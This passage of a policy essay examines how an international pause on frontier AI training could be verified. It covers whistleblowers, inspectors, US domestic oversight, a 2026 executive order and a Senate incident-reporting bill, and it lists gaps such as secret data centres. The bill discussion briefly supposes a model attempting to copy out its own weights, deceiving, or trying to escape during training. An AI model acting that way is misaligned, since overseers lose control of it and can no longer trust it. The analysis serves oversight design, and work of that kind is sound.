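Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective of the 28 methods in his paper at exposing secret projects, and neither needs new technology. There are probably only thousands or tens of thousands of frontier researchers, so people might notice if a group of them suddenly left their usual work.

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention are allowed to interview staff at a facility. Inspectors at an exempt AI site could similarly ask each engineer a short, agreed list of questions, such as whether she had worked on any training run missing from the declaration. She wouldn't need to describe the model. Inspectors could also stay on site permanently, as American regulators have done at nuclear power plants since 1978.

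Whistleblowers take a much greater risk when the work is secret. Under present American law, an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a classified training run could go to prison. The *If Anyone Builds It* article would forbid such prosecutions and offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Defence ministries would probably resist protection that broad, but they might accept a narrower rule that protects disclosures about sites, chips and FLOP but keeps targets and military plans secret. Rewards could also help. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion.

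### Whether a government can check itself

Legislators and officials with security clearances can see more than any foreign inspector. In the United States, the Pentagon must report each year to congressional defence committees on its most closely guarded programmes and normally give 30 days' notice before it starts a new one. The defence secretary can limit some reports to the committees' senior members. Congress would therefore probably learn of an exempt programme, but the information might reach very few members, and they would need technical staff to judge the programme's figures.

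The Pentagon's inspector general could compare the programme's treaty declarations with its internal records, so anyone falsifying the figures would have to deceive two sets of auditors. But the defence secretary can block an investigation that involves sensitive plans or intelligence, though Congress must be told. The president can also remove the inspector general, as President Trump did in January 2025, when he dismissed more than a dozen others as well. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

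On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on testing advanced models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to create a classified benchmark for cyber capabilities. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing requirement. Google and Microsoft had already agreed in May to share models for national-security purposes, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*.

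The order would do little to police an exempt programme. It covers private developers' models, and its deadlines depend on a release that a classified model may never have. As R&D World (2026) points out, it is triggered by a model's skill at cyber operations, so it might not cover a model that was much better at AI research or biology. It also doesn't require anyone to report training compute. A halt would need tests at fixed points during and after training, whether or not the ministry planned to release the model.

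The NSA has the expertise and clearances to do the testing, but it belongs to the Pentagon and might run an exempt programme itself. Civilian specialists at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose director has only a consulting role under the order, would be more independent. Testers inside the state can find dangerous abilities and honest mistakes, and if they report directly to the legislature, they may restrain a ministry that wants to break the rules. They are much less useful against a violation the head of government has approved. A rival government would have little reason to believe them, so domestic checks can't replace foreign inspection, though they can support it.

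### The Senate bill on incident reporting

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026) on the day Trump signed the order. The bill would require the Pentagon's frontier-AI suppliers to report serious incidents. They would have 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights, a model's attempt to copy out its own weights, or sabotage of its training data. They would have seven days to report newly found weaknesses and worrying behaviour, including deception and automated research towards more powerful AI. The defence secretary would then have seven days to notify the Armed Services Committees.

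This would help with accidents. If a model tried to escape during exempt training, the supplier would be legally required to report it, and Congress would hear about it within about ten days of the discovery. The secretary would also have to report incidents that the department discovered itself, which would cover some government-run projects.

The bill would be much weaker as a check on the size of a programme. It does not require FLOP to be reported, and worrying behaviour must be reported only if the supplier had not already disclosed it to the department. So if the Pentagon ordered a model that could automate AI research and knew that it worked, that ability would not trigger a report. The secretary also decides which models count as frontier models. Congress would get 15 days' notice before AI was first used in sensitive roles such as targeting, but the training would be over by then.

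Two additions would make the bill useful during a halt. First, suppliers would report the compute used in each exempt run, and any overrun would count as an incident. Second, the reports should also go to the intelligence committees, since the bill covers only the Pentagon and its suppliers, not a separate agency such as the CIA. This bill, too, will lapse in January if it does not pass.

### Signs that should prompt an inquiry

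None of these signs proves a violation, but each would justify questions and perhaps an extra visit:

- A site that only runs existing models draws high, steady power for weeks without a matching rise in use.
- The chips at a site don't match the manufacturers' sales records.
- A ministry recruits many specialists in large-scale training, although its declared runs are small.
- A model performs much better in tests than its declared training would explain. Scher warns that such results can only justify further investigation, because nobody can predict capability precisely from compute.
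- A ministry repeatedly delays visits, restricts access without offering an alternative, or corrects its figures just before inspectors arrive.

Inspectors should give particular weight to a lack of cooperation. Podvig writes that on-site inspections rarely uncover violations directly, and that in most past cases the most reliable sign of a violation was a state's unwillingness to cooperate or explain itself. A ministry with real secrets may also be uncooperative, so the rules should always give it another way to show compliance.

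### What present tools would probably miss

Scher cites a study of the technical advances behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had made about half of those advances with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size, so a ban on secret research would depend heavily on people reporting it.

An undeclared site just below 10 megawatts could hold about 7,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation, these chips would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks. Satellites might miss the site, but purchase records or an informant might expose it. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem in verifying research limits, and inspections at declared sites do little to solve it.

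Inspectors can measure the size of a lawful training run more easily than they can tell whether forbidden research improved it. They could review the code for new techniques, but Scher expects improvements in training data to be hard to detect.

Copying a finished model's weights takes almost no computation, so chip counts and FLOP records would not show that a ministry had given a copy to a contractor or an ally.

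If a site's chips ran at 45% utilisation when inspectors had assumed 40%, the site would have done about 12% more computation than they estimated. Negotiators should therefore set the compute ceiling far enough below the level they consider dangerous that an error of this size would not take a site past that level.
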